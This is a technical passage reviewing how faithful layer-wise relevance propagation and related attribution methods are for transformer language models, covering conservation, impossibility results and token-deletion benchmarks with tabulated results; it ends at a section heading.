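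Attributions can depend on implementation far more than in these examples. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) places several images in a grid and connects each classifier to only one of them, so the other images cannot affect its output. One LRP rule, the $z^+$ rule, divides relevance only among positive terms. Inserting an extra linear layer that leaves the function unchanged makes this rule move nearly all the relevance to the disconnected images.

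An attribution can conserve relevance and still be unfaithful. Suppose the output is $x_1+99x_2-99x_2$, with both inputs equal to 1 and a separate neuron for each term. The input $x_2$ has no effect, but the $z^+$ rule ignores the negative term and gives $x_2$ 99% of the relevance. The epsilon rule gives $x_2$ a relevance of $99-99=0$.

### Leave-one-out scores in BERT

You and colleagues then compared attributions with leave-one-out scores on BERT-base models that classify movie reviews, using short texts from SST and longer ones from IMDB. They deleted a token by hiding it from the attention layers. They also removed many tokens in order of relevance and scored each ranking by the same kind of area between two curves as in the MambaLRP tests. Attention rollout, one of the comparison methods, multiplies attention weights across layers and ignores everything else.

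| Method | SST, correlation with leave-one-out | IMDB, correlation with leave-one-out | SST, removing many tokens | IMDB, removing many tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 | 0.12 | −0.72 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.35 | 1.47 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 6.75 |
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 3.14 |

CP-LRP agreed with leave-one-out much better than AttnLRP did on SST, but the two methods agreed with it about equally well on IMDB. You et al. suggest that features may be more correlated in long reviews.

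Leave-one-out scores (last row) are perfect by definition for single deletions, yet both LRP variants did as well or better when many tokens were removed, and about twice as well on IMDB. The IMDB test removed tokens in blocks of 16, which may explain part of the gap. Deleting one word can leave a model's output unchanged if other words carry the same information, so the effects of single deletions are a poor guide to the effects of removing many words. On SST, AttnLRP did better than CP-LRP on one test and much worse on the other, so calling either "more faithful" without naming the intervention would be misleading.

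To find out which layers caused the disagreement, You and colleagues switched from AttnLRP's treatment of attention to CP-LRP's in some of BERT's 12 layers at a time. The correlations with leave-one-out were:

| Layers that bypass the softmax | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| None (AttnLRP) | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| 1 to 6 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 7 to 12 | 0.55 | 0.26 |
| 11 and 12 | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| 10 only | 0.32 | 0.25 |
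| All (CP-LRP) | 0.52 | 0.26 |

They conclude that bypassing the softmax helps most in middle and later layers. They link this to flatter attention in several of those layers, where the derivative can miss the large effect of removing one score. The SST results clearly support that conclusion, but the IMDB results support it only weakly, since bypassing the softmax in the first six layers helped more than in the last six, and bypassing it in the last two reduced the agreement.

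The experiment also cannot show that the softmax rule alone is to blame, because CP-LRP both skips the softmax and gives the values all of the relevance instead of half. You et al. acknowledge that they tested only BERT and a simple linear attention network, and that masking tokens may produce inputs unlike those the model saw in training.

### What the impossibility theorem covers

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) argue that conservation can make an attribution less useful. They ask whether you can tell from a feature's score alone how the model behaves near the current input, for example whether raising the feature would raise the output.

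Their theorem concerns methods with two properties. A method is complete if its scores sum to the output minus the average output on a set of reference inputs. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature's score depends only on its own function. For any such method and any sufficiently flexible class of models, every test based on the score satisfies

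$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

Here sensitivity is the worst-case rate of correct answers for models that have the behavior in question, and specificity is the same rate for models that don't. Tossing a coin achieves 0.5 on both, so using the score is not guaranteed to do better than guessing.

The proof uses a model that is a sum of functions, each of a single feature. Linearity and completeness require each feature's score to equal the change in its function from the reference to the input. One can keep the function fixed near the input and alter it elsewhere to give that change any value.

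Two functions of a single number illustrate the problem, with an input of $x=2$ and a reference of 0:

$$f_1=\text{ReLU}(x-1),\qquad f_2=2\,\text{ReLU}(x)-3\,\text{ReLU}(x-1)$$

Both output 0 at the reference and 1 at the input. But at $x=2$ the first function is rising and the second is falling.

| Method | Score of $x$ in $f_1$ | Score of $x$ in $f_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and Shapley values | 1 | 1 |
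| Epsilon rule, biases left out of the sum | 1 | 1 |
| Epsilon rule, biases keep their share | 2 | −2 |

The epsilon rule distinguishes the two functions only when the biases absorb some of the relevance, −1 in the first case and 3 in the second. The score of $x$ can then vary with the slope because it no longer has to equal the output.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that SHAP and integrated gradients are complete and linear. Their theorem does not directly apply to LRP, because it assumes that an attribution depends only on the function a network computes, while LRP's scores also depend on how the network implements that function. But the same construction makes any LRP variant fail if it distributes the whole output among the inputs. In a network with a separate branch for each feature, all the relevance that enters a branch must end up on its feature, regardless of the branch's slope at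 the input. This argument does not apply to the epsilon rule when biases absorb relevance, as they do in BERT and GPT-2.

Conserving scores can still be meaningful despite the theorem. In the example, the score of 1 correctly gives how much the output would change if $x$ went from 2 back to the reference. The guarantee fails for questions about what happens near $x=2$. Someone comparing two specific prompts can avoid this problem by using one as the reference, at least when the prompts differ in a single word.

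The worst case could be rare in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They tested whether attribution scores could be used to tell which way to change a feature and whether the model was sensitive to it. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients and two other local methods did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but every method was close to guessing on images. None of the networks was a transformer, so the results provide little direct evidence about token attributions.

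The researchers recommend defining the question and then querying the model. For ten features and a model whose output can't change faster than its input, they calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough to detect over 90% of cases where a 5% change in the features moves the output by more than 1%, with no false alarms. That is a lot of computation for one explanation, so approximations that need less remain attractive.

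*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a machine-checked proof that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The proof relies on there being equally good models that use the features differently. The result therefore matters most when a claim about features is meant to hold for more than one trained model, and less when explaining a single prediction from one transformer.

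### A conserving rule that ignores the later layers

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) show in *When Explanations Lie* that rules that conserve relevance at every layer can still produce heatmaps with the same pattern whichever output they explain. The $z^+$ rule never passes back a negative share, so each layer multiplies the relevance by a matrix with no negative entries. Sixt et al. prove that under mild conditions a long product of such matrices approaches a matrix of rank one, which turns every relevance vector into a multiple of the same vector.

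Two neurons per layer are enough to see it. Suppose each neuron passes 60% of its relevance to the neuron directly below it and 40% to the other one. Starting with all the relevance on one neuron or the other gives:

| Layers passed | Starting from the first neuron | Starting from the second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 |
| 1 | 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.4 and 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.52 and 0.48 | 0.48 and 0.52 |
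| 3 | 0.504 and 0.496 | 0.496 and 0.504 |

The total is exactly 1 in every row, but after three layers the explanations of two opposite outputs are almost identical. Negative shares prevent this. If each neuron instead passes on 2 and −1 times its relevance, three layers give 14 and −13 for one output and −13 and 14 for the other. Both totals are still 1 and the explanations stay far apart, but the scores are much larger.

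Sixt and colleagues confirmed the effect on two image classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, with 200 ImageNet images. In one test, they computed heatmaps for a randomly chosen class instead of the correct one. In another, they replaced the weights of the later layers with random numbers. A faithful heatmap should change in both cases, because the output does. Under the $z^+$ rule, the heatmaps barely changed. For one image, the heatmap for "Persian cat" was nearly indistinguishable from the one for "King Charles spaniel".

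How far this applies depends on the rule:

| LRP rule | Finding |
|---|---|
| $z^+$, also called $\alpha1\beta0$ | The theorem applies, and the experiments agree |
| $\alpha2\beta1$, which subtracts some negative evidence | Not in the theorem, but showed the same convergence in experiments |
| Epsilon rule in the last layers, $\alpha\beta$ rules in the convolutions | Heatmaps responded to the class on VGG-16, mostly through coarse changes in brightness, while ResNet-50 still showed convergence |
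| Epsilon rule without a stabilizer | No convergence, because it equals gradient times input on these networks |

DeepLIFT also passed. Language models mostly use the epsilon rule, so this result is not evidence against AttnLRP or CP-LRP as normally applied to text. The gamma rule approaches the $z^+$ rule as $\gamma$ grows, which is one more reason to keep $\gamma$ small in vision transformers.

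Defenders of LRP replied with evidence that the $z^+$ rule works. In 2022, Leila Arras, Ahmed Osman and Wojciech Samek tested it on a network that answers questions about pictures of simple objects, where the relevant objects are known. The heatmaps highlighted the right objects particularly well, and the researchers suggested that the convergence might matter only in networks with very many layers.

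Sixt and Landgraf repeated the experiment with a network of similar accuracy (93.5%) and compared 1,000 heatmaps. Changing the question moved the highlighted region, but explaining a wrong answer instead of the right one left the heatmap visually unchanged. They traced this to the architecture, which combines the question with the image features before the final layers. A heatmap can therefore look plausible because it highlights the object the question asks about, yet fail a test of faithfulness because it doesn't reflect how those layers chose the answer.

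Other LRP researchers accepted that the heatmaps were insensitive to the class and changed the method, for example by using the epsilon rule in the last layers or by subtracting the heatmap for all other classes. Sixt and colleagues object that these changes do not affect the convergence in the earlier layers.

### Does deep Taylor decomposition justify the rules?

Even if conservation does not determine the scores, a theory could still justify a particular choice of them. Deep Taylor decomposition treats each neuron's relevance as a function of the layer below and approximates that function linearly around a chosen root point, usually one where the relevance is zero. Each input's share is the difference between its value and its value at the root point, multiplied by the slope for that input.

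The neuron from the gamma rule example shows how much depends on the root point. It computes $\text{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$ with inputs of 10 and 9, so its output is 1. The output first reaches zero where $x_1=x_2$, and every point on that line is a candidate:

| Root point | Share of $x_1$ | Share of $x_2$ | Resulting rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| (9, 9) | 1 | 0 | $z^+$ rule |
| (9.5, 9.5), the nearest | 0.5 | 0.5 | $w^2$ rule |
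| (0, 0) | 10 | −9 | Epsilon rule |

In general, the root point $(t,t)$ gives shares of $10-t$ and $t-9$. Every pair of shares that sums to 1 therefore has its own root point, so for this neuron the theory allows exactly the attributions that conserve relevance.

Sixt and Landgraf prove that, for ReLU networks, the procedure reduces to the gradient times the distance from the root point if the root points stay fixed under small changes to a layer's input. This is gradient times input when the root is zero. They also prove that if the points move with the input, their movement adds a term that one can choose freely, so the theory can justify any explanation.

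They also show that the standard rules break the theory's requirements. In a ReLU network, the straight-line approximation is only valid within the region where the slope stays constant, so the root point has to lie in the same region as the input. On a small network with random weights, the gamma rule with $\gamma=1$ met a necessary condition for this in only 38.7% of cases.

These results remove a justification for the rules, but they do not show that any rule's scores are wrong. Sixt and Landgraf quote a 2019 overview by LRP's developers that recommends inspecting the network's layers and asking people which explanation they find most understandable. This is sensible for making heatmaps readable, but it favors explanations that people find plausible, which may not be faithful.

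The critique matters for transformers because Achtibat and colleagues also derive their rules from Taylor expansions, one operation at a time, and also had to choose the expansion points. Smooth activations such as GELU make the full theory even harder to apply, since Sixt and Landgraf show that applying it through $n$ layers involves derivatives up to order $n$. AttnLRP avoids these derivatives by using the identity rule at the activation and treating the relevance that arrives at each operation as given. This needs only one backward pass, but the method can no longer be described as a Taylor expansion of the whole model.

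## Tests that delete input tokens from language models

Neither conservation nor Taylor expansions determine a single set of propagation rules, so researchers have to compare the rules by experiment. Most commonly, they delete tokens from a text in the order an attribution ranks them and measure how the model's output changes.

### The area between two curves

The MambaLRP ablations used a token-deletion test. It deletes tokens from most to least relevant and plots the model's output, such as the logit of the original prediction, which should fall quickly if the ranking is good. It also plots the output when the least relevant tokens are deleted first, which should stay high for as long as possible. The score is the area between the two curves, so higher is better.

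Deleting a token usually means replacing it, so that the other tokens keep their positions. Achtibat and colleagues set the token's embedding vector to zero, while Ali and colleagues substitute the unknown-word token.

Suppose a classifier reads "dull start but superb ending", and its logit for "positive" is simply the sum of five contributions: −2 for "dull", 0 for "start", 2 for "but", 5 for "superb" and 1 for "ending". The full text has a logit of 6. An attribution that ranks the words correctly gives these curves:

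| Words deleted | Most relevant first | Logit | Least relevant first | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 6 | – | 6 |
| 1 | superb | 1 | dull | 8 |
| 2 | but | −1 | start | 8 |
| 3 | ending | −2 | ending | 7 |
| 4 | start | −2 | but | 5 |
| 5 | dull | 0 | superb | 0 |

The logits average 0.33 in the first order and 5.67 in the second, so the score is 5.33. An attribution that wrongly ranked "ending" above "superb" would score 3.67, and the reverse of the correct ranking would score −5.33. Random rankings score zero on average, because deleting a given number of random words has the same expected effect on both curves.

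Some tests start from an empty text and add words back, most relevant first. This produces the same six texts as deleting the least relevant words first, but in reverse order, so it measures only one of the two curves.

One deletion curve alone can be misleading. Achtibat and colleagues compared AttnLRP on an image transformer with AtMan, which suppresses the attention paid to one token at a time. When they deleted the least relevant pixels first, the logit averaged 7.67 for AttnLRP and 6.27 for AtMan, a fairly small difference. When they deleted the most relevant pixels first, it averaged 1.48 for AttnLRP and 5.57 for AtMan. AtMan was reasonably good at identifying unimportant pixels but poor at identifying important ones.

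### A deletion score ignores the total

The area between the curves depends only on how an attribution ranks the tokens. Adding the same number to every token's score leaves the ranking unchanged, so anyone can make an attribution conserve relevance without changing the area. If five scores sum to 4 and the logit is 6, adding 0.4 to each score makes them sum to 6.

Deletion tests can therefore show whether rules that conserve relevance inside the model rank tokens better, as the argument for conservation implies they should, but not whether a correct total is valuable in itself.

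Scores also depend on the model's logits and the task, so a method that scores 2 on one dataset and 10 on another has not necessarily done better on the second.

### Freezing attention and normalization separately

An early test of conserving rules in transformers came from Ali and colleagues, who froze the attention weights and the normalization divisor separately as well as together. They started from a text made up entirely of unknown-word tokens, restored the original tokens from most to least relevant, and measured the area under the curve of the correct class's probability:

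| Dataset | Random order | Gradient times input | Attention frozen | Normalization frozen | Both frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 movie reviews | 0.664 | 0.847 | 0.855 | 0.907 | 0.908 |
| IMDB movie reviews | 0.673 | 0.920 | 0.911 | 0.935 | 0.939 |
| Tweets, emotion | 0.516 | 0.652 | 0.675 | 0.735 | 0.750 |
| Tweets, hate speech | 0.640 | 0.772 | 0.797 | 0.829 | 0.838 |
| Tweets, sentiment | 0.484 | 0.651 | 0.668 | 0.710 | 0.713 |
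| MELD dialogue, sentiment | 0.460 | 0.591 | 0.594 | 0.632 | 0.635 |
| Semaine dialogue, emotion | 0.432 | 0.529 | 0.544 | 0.593 | 0.606 |

Freezing both did best on every dataset, and freezing normalization alone produced 79% to 98% of the improvement. This fits the argument for conservation, because gradient times input loses nearly all the relevance at normalization.

But freezing the divisor also changes how the entries of a vector share the relevance, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the total or the distribution mattered. Rescaling the gradient scores to the right total at each normalization layer could separate the two in principle, but those scores sum to almost zero, so this would mean dividing by a tiny number.

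Freezing the attention weights makes each head conserve relevance, but on its own it helped much less. On IMDB it did slightly worse than gradient times input. On SST-2, adding it to frozen normalization raised the score by only 0.001.

Freezing helped more in the other test, which removed the tokens with the smallest absolute relevance first and measured the squared change in the logits, where lower is better. On SST-2, this error was 2.10 for gradient times input, 2.02 with frozen attention, 1.78 with frozen normalization and 1.56 with both. This test ranks tokens by absolute relevance, so its result depends on which scores are near zero and would change if a constant were added to all of them.

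Because Ali and colleagues left the MLP activations unchanged, their results say nothing about whether conserving relevance through the MLPs helps.

### Results on Llama 2

Achtibat and colleagues tested a much larger set of methods on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, using 4,000 texts per task. For IMDB, they trained a linear layer on top of the frozen model to classify reviews, which reached 93% accuracy. For Wikipedia, they gave the model the first 512 tokens of an article and explained its prediction of the next word. The areas between the curves were:

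| Method | IMDB | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | −0.01 | −0.07 |
| Gradient times input | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.23 | 4.05 |
| Attention rollout | −0.64 | −3.49 |
| Gradient-weighted attention rollout | 1.61 | 9.79 |
| CP-LRP | 1.72 | 7.85 |
| AttnLRP | 2.50 | 10.93 |

The standard errors were about 0.05 on IMDB and at most 0.15 on Wikipedia, so AttnLRP's lead is unlikely to be due to chance.

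Gradient times input ranked tokens barely better than a random order, although it had clearly been useful on the classifiers that Ali and colleagues tested. One likely reason is that every block of Llama 2 contains a gated MLP, where gradient times input doubles the relevance. Errors can also build up over more layers in a deep model.

Integrated gradients might have scored higher with more steps along its path. Achtibat and colleagues used only 20, which is too few to capture the sudden change at the first normalization layer if the path starts from all-zero vectors.

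Gradient-weighted attention rollout is a later version of Chefer and colleagues' heatmap method that replaces the relevance of the attention weights with the weights themselves. Its scores are never negative and do not sum to the logit. It still beat CP-LRP by a wide margin on Wikipedia and came close to it on IMDB, so a method can rank tokens well without conserving relevance.

The same method had done worse than gradient times input on five of the seven text datasets Ali and colleagues used. The better method for ranking tokens evidently depends on the model and the task.

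### Which of AttnLRP's rules helped

To find out where AttnLRP's advantage came from, Achtibat and colleagues started with CP-LRP and replaced its rules in two steps:

| Rules | IMDB | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights and gates frozen (CP-LRP) | 1.72 | 7.85 |
| AttnLRP's rules in attention, gates frozen | 2.09 | 9.49 |
| AttnLRP's rules in attention, half rule at gates | 2.50 | 10.93 |

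The half rule at the gates accounts for about half of the total improvement on both tasks. A frozen gate and the half rule both conserve relevance, so conservation cannot explain this gain.

Conservation also does not easily explain why AttnLRP's handling of attention ranks tokens better than CP-LRP's. If only relevance that reaches the tokens counts as conserved, AttnLRP conserves less than CP-LRP because its softmax absorbs some. If the absorbed relevance also counts, both methods conserve relevance, so the improvement must have another cause.

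These ablations do not isolate the identity rule, because no relevance reaches the SiLU when the gates are frozen, and the last step introduces the half rule and the identity rule together. The closest evidence so far is the MambaLRP ablation, where the identity rule made little difference. The effect could be larger in a plain MLP, where all the relevance must pass through the GELU.

### Newer models

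The 2024 results came from a single language model, but *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) covers six. Its method starts with the vector that the final matrix uses to compute the chosen token's logit and carries that vector backward through the model. An input token's score is the dot product of its embedding and the resulting vector.

Layer-wise Target Propagation (LTP) has adjustable weights that divide credit between the branches of a product. With the default weights, its formulas reduce to AttnLRP's rules: a frozen normalization divisor, the identity rule at the SiLU, the half rule at products and a linearized softmax. The LTP study has no LRP baseline, but it effectively tests AttnLRP's rules on newer models.

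The main dataset, Known 1000, consists of factual statements for the model to complete. Jantsch and colleagues replaced token embeddings with zeros and tracked the probability of the correct next token. One curve removes the highest-ranked tokens, and the other keeps only those tokens. The table gives the difference in area:

| Model | Random order | Gradient times input | Integrated gradients | Best other baseline | LTP |
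|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.56 | 8.69 | 14.57 | 19.57 (last-layer attention) | 28.09 |
| Llama 2 7B | 7.47 | 9.00 | 13.72 | 22.32 (last-layer attention) | 28.81 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 8.12 | 7.41 | 8.63 | 20.50 (DePass) | 15.83 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 9.79 | 5.40 | 9.10 | 21.55 (last-layer attention) | 31.03 |
| Mistral 7B | 6.71 | 11.87 | 28.42 | 27.89 (DePass) | 36.07 |
| GPT-2 Large | 7.88 | 7.57 | 10.05 | 13.05 (DePass) | 18.23 |

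Deleting tokens in a random order gives a score well above zero here, so the right baseline for each method is the random score for the same model. Gradient times input scored close to random or worse on every model except Mistral. These poor results match the earlier finding on Llama 2.

LTP did best on five of the six models. On Qwen 3, it did worse than DePass, a slower method that splits each hidden vector into parts and carries them forward through the model with the activations frozen.

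The gap was larger on IMDB reviews. With Llama 3.1, LTP scored 30.17, while the best baseline scored 11.89, gradient times input 1.69 and a random order 1.49. With Llama 2, however, averaging the attention weights scored 31.85 and LTP 26.32. Given these exceptions, the study's claim that LTP is consistently the most faithful method is a little too strong.

Jantsch and colleagues also measured how far the sum of the token scores was from the logit, using 200 examples from Known 1000. The normalized error was 0.73 for LTP and 1.01 for gradient times input. Scores that summed to nearly zero would give an error of about 1. LTP's sums apparently missed the logit by a wide margin too, but its rankings were far better than those of gradient times input.

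### Varying the split at the gates

The adjustable weights make it possible to compare many ways of dividing relevance, all of which conserve it at the gate. Jantsch and colleagues varied the share that goes to the ungated branch of the MLP, using Llama 3.1 and IMDB:

| Share to the ungated branch | Score |
|---|---|
| 0% | 32.42 |
| 20% | 38.06 |
| 40% | 38.88 |
| 50% (half rule) | 38.26 |
| 60% | 36.93 |
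| 90% | 29.56 |
| 100% (frozen gate) | 26.15 |

Freezing the gate was the worst of these choices, which agrees with the ablation on Llama 2. The results also suggest that nothing is special about an exactly equal split, since anything from 20% to 60% worked about as well. Conservation allows every row of the table, but the scores differ by almost 13 points. (The default settings scored 38.26 here and 30.17 in the main comparison on the same model and dataset, so only comparisons within the sweep are safe.)

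The same experiment included versions with frozen attention weights. Together, they show how the two choices interact:

| | Gates frozen | Half rule at gates |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights frozen | 27.44 | 28.37 |
| AttnLRP's rules in attention | 26.15 | 38.26 |

Changing only one of the rules made little difference, but changing both raised the score by almost 11 points. On Llama 2, AttnLRP's attention rules had helped even with the gates frozen. The reason for this difference is unclear, and the newer results come from a single run without error estimates. If rules do interact this strongly, an ablation that changes them one after another cannot measure how much each contributes, because the result depends on the order.

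Sending relevance to the query and keys but not the values scored just 6.78. So the content that a head copies still matters a great deal, even though ignoring the attention weights also lowers the score.

### Explaining answers several sentences long

Tests like these explain one predicted token. A model that reasons step by step may use the prompt to write an intermediate sentence and then base its answer mainly on that sentence. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) traces the prompt's indirect influence on the answer.

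The method first applies an existing attribution method to each generated sentence, scoring both the prompt and the sentences generated before it. It sets negative scores to zero and rescales the rest to sum to 1. Suppose the answer gets 70% of its influence from an intermediate sentence and 30% from the question, and the intermediate sentence gets 60% from one fact in the prompt and 40% from another. The two facts then receive 42% and 28% of the credit for the answer, and the question keeps its 30%. Dropping the intermediate sentence, as earlier methods did, would give all the credit to the question.

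This rescaling is a form of conservation because it neither adds nor removes credit between one sentence and the next. Unlike LRP, it does not involve the model's internal layers. Walker and Ewetz tested neither LRP nor plain gradient times input.

In the deletion test, they replaced prompt sentences with end-of-sequence tokens, most relevant first, and measured the area under the curve of the output's probability. Here lower is better. The table shows results for MorehopQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts:

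| Base method | Llama 3 8B, direct | Llama 3 8B, graph | Qwen 3 8B, direct | Qwen 3 8B, graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.474 | 0.412 | 0.395 | 0.361 |
| Attention times integrated gradients | 0.470 | 0.418 | 0.383 | 0.369 |
| Context length probing | 0.332 | 0.320 | 0.249 | 0.236 |
| ReAGent | 0.358 | 0.319 | 0.307 | 0.233 |
| Replacing one sentence at a time | 0.341 | 0.307 | 0.305 | 0.230 |

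The graph improved the result in all 120 comparisons, which covered three datasets, four models and two versions of the metric. The two methods based on integrated gradients did worst on this dataset. But the comparison favors methods that replace sentences to compute their scores, because the test also replaces sentences. Two of these methods, context length probing and replacing one sentence at a time, use the same end-of-sequence tokens as the test.

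Walker and Ewetz also tested removing the requirement that the shares sum to 1, using Qwen 3 8B on 100 MorehopQA questions. The area rose from 0.186 to 0.212, a worse result, when the base method was one-sentence replacement. With attention times integrated gradients, it fell from 0.351 to 0.346, but a difference that small could easily be noise.

They give an example in which values grew out of control as they passed through the graph without rescaling. As with the doubling at gates, keeping the total fixed can improve a ranking by stopping long paths from dominating it, even if the total itself is unimportant.

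### Stronger baselines than a random order

Most deletion studies include a random deletion order as a baseline, but it is easy to beat. A method that favors rare words, or words near the end of the prompt, might beat it without reflecting anything the model computed.

*Attribution-Based Diagnostics for Single-Cell Foundation Models* (Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues, 2026) uses a more demanding comparison. It applies LRP to language models from the Pythia and Gemma 2 families that receive each cell as a list of gene names, sorted from most to least active. Most of the relevance went to genes near the start of the list. Those genes might be informative, or the models might give more weight to early positions regardless of which genes are there.

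The researchers therefore compared LRP with a ranking by gene activity alone, which requires no model. LRP was much better at placing known marker genes for the cell type near the top. Their test compares scores with biological knowledge instead of deleting genes, but deletion tests could use the same kind of control. Ranking tokens by frequency or position would show how much of a method's score comes from simple patterns in the text.

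They also found that when two similar cell types shared marker genes, those genes had almost no relevance apart from their interactions with the rest of the list. The effect of deleting such a gene would depend heavily on which others remained, so the order of deletion could change the results of a test that deletes genes cumulatively.

### Deleted text is unlike training data

When tokens are deleted, the output may change because the altered text is unusual rather than because the deleted words are missing. Leave-one-out scores have the same problem. Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that the test is sensitive to what replaces the deleted tokens.

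They reply that measuring the area between two curves reduces the problem. If every deletion in the five-word example also lowered the logit by 1 because it made the text less natural, both curves would be 2.5 lower on average, and the area between them would still be 5.33.

Deletion tests work only if the damage to the sentence depends on how many tokens are deleted, not which ones. Removing "not" or a verb may confuse a model more than removing an adjective. A method that ranks such words highly would then score well because removing them breaks the sentence, whether or not they supported the original prediction.

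A test that replaces embeddings with zeros may favor LRP, because the identity rule and the half rule both rest on comparisons with zero. There is some evidence that the results do not depend on this choice. CP-LRP still beat gradient times input when Ali and colleagues used unknown-word tokens instead, and halving the gradient at products still helped when Edin and colleagues used whitespace.

Jantsch and colleagues deleted tokens only from within the review or passage, leaving the rest of the prompt intact so that it still specified the task. They also compared their rankings of attention heads with activation patching, which uses values from real prompts. This comparison supports the method's scores for heads but does not directly validate its scores for tokens.

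One could also replace words with plausible alternatives. ReAGent does this to compute attributions, with a second language model suggesting the replacements. The text then looks more natural, but a good replacement may restore the information that the test was supposed to remove. Training a model on masked text, as Madsen and colleagues did, avoids that problem but isn't an option for someone who wants to explain an existing model.

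### Models can answer from memory

Another objection is that a model may need very little of the text. A few words might be enough to identify a famous film whose critical reception was covered in the training data. A Wikipedia article might have appeared so often in that data that the model can continue a sentence with most of the context missing. Deleting even the most relevant words would then change the output little, and a good attribution would get a low score.

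Deletion tests can still be informative when a model answers from memory. The model needs the name of a person or place to recall the right fact, so deleting words can reveal which ones triggered the recall. Jantsch and colleagues deliberately kept only the Known 1000 statements that the model could complete correctly.

Deletion tests run into difficulty when the output changes little whichever tokens are deleted. On IMDB, when tokens were deleted from Llama 3.1's input in random order, the correct answer kept about 84% of its original probability on average. One possible reason is that the model had memorized the reviews. Reviews also repeat their verdict in different words, and the model may favor one answer when little of the input remains.

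One reply is that deletion results are still correct in such cases. If the output stays the same without certain words, it did not depend on them, and a faithful attribution should give them little relevance. The test uses the same texts and model for every method, so the scores move closer together but remain comparable.

That reply fails if the model uses memory only as a backup. The model might copy an answer from the passage when it is present and recall the same answer when it is missing. Deleting the passage would then leave the answer unchanged, and the passage would appear unimportant even though the model used it on the original input. Edin and colleagues' firing squad example illustrates the same problem.

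A better solution is to choose tasks that the model cannot solve from memory. In one of Walker and Ewetz's tasks, the prompt contains nine claims and the model has to list some of them. The model may have learned all the claims in training, but only the prompt determines which ones it can list. For ordinary questions, researchers can first delete the whole passage and keep only the examples the model then gets wrong.

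## Tests against annotated answers and activation patching

Researchers can also leave the text intact and check whether an attribution's highest scores fall on the words an annotator marked as the right ones. This avoids the unnatural inputs that deletion creates, but it relies on a judgment about the text instead of a measurement of the model. Nobody can annotate the right answer for components inside the model, such as attention heads, so researchers replace a component's activation and measure how the output changes.

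### Finding the subject of a verb

Arras and colleagues built a benchmark from about 29,000 Wikipedia sentences that earlier researchers had collected to study grammar in language models. The model has to choose the singular or plural form of a verb. Each sentence has one to four nouns between the subject and the verb that differ from the subject in number. In "The keys to the cabinet are", for example, a model that matched the verb to the nearest noun would choose "is". The six models tested chose the right form 92% to 97% of the time. BERT read the whole sentence with the verb hidden, while GPT-2 and Llama read only the part before the verb.

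The researchers attributed the difference between the two forms' logits to the input tokens, using only sentences that the model got right. A parser, a program that analyzes grammar, identified each sentence's subject. An attribution scored a hit if either of its two highest-scoring tokens belonged to the subject.

The comparison includes AttnLRP and a version of CP-LRP that also applies the identity rule in the MLPs. It also includes ALTI-Logit, which Javier Ferrando and others introduced in 2023. ALTI-Logit first divides the logit among the attention layers and MLPs according to what each layer's output added at the final position. It then traces the attention layers' shares back to the tokens, with the attention weights and normalization divisors frozen. The MLPs keep their shares and send nothing further back. Ignoring biases,

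$$\sum_t R_t+\sum_l R_{\text{MLP},l}=\text{logit}$$

where $R_t$ is the score of token $t$ and $R_{\text{MLP},l}$ is the share of the MLP in layer $l$. The scores on the tokens alone therefore do not sum to the logit. Arras and colleagues extended the method to Llama, but adapting it to BERT would have required a substantial redesign.

The table gives the share of hits:

| Method | BERT-base | BERT-large | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B |
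|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.080 | 0.080 | 0.277 | 0.277 | 0.241 | 0.241 |
| Gradient times input | 0.292 | 0.212 | 0.262 | 0.321 | 0.365 | 0.377 |
| Size of the gradient | 0.775 | 0.555 | 0.592 | 0.579 | 0.283 | 0.275 |
| ALTI-Logit | – | – | 0.867 | 0.885 | 0.690 | 0.614 |
| CP-LRP | 0.688 | 0.560 | 0.738 | 0.823 | 0.690 | 0.747 |
| AttnLRP | 0.775 | 0.641 | 0.705 | 0.779 | 0.884 | 0.885 |

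Random scores do worse on BERT because its inputs are longer, about 30 tokens on average compared with 11 for the other models.

AttnLRP was clearly the best method on Llama, but on GPT-2 it did worse than both CP-LRP and ALTI-Logit. AttnLRP and CP-LRP differ only in their rules for products and the softmax. BERT and GPT-2 have no gated MLPs, so on these models the two methods differ only in how they handle attention. Sending relevance to the queries and keys evidently helped on BERT and hurt on GPT-2. Arras and colleagues could not explain why the results vary so much between model families with mostly similar components.

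Whether a method conserves relevance also does not predict its results well. Gradient magnitude has no sign and no fixed total, yet it tied with AttnLRP on BERT-base and was slightly ahead there on the mean reciprocal rank of the highest-scoring subject token (0.718 compared with 0.705). On Llama, it was barely better than chance. ALTI-Logit led on GPT-2 even though it leaves part of the logit in the MLPs. Gradient times input was slightly worse than chance on GPT-2 small, although it ranked tokens fairly well in Ali and colleagues' deletion tests on smaller classifiers.

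### What the parser's answer leaves out

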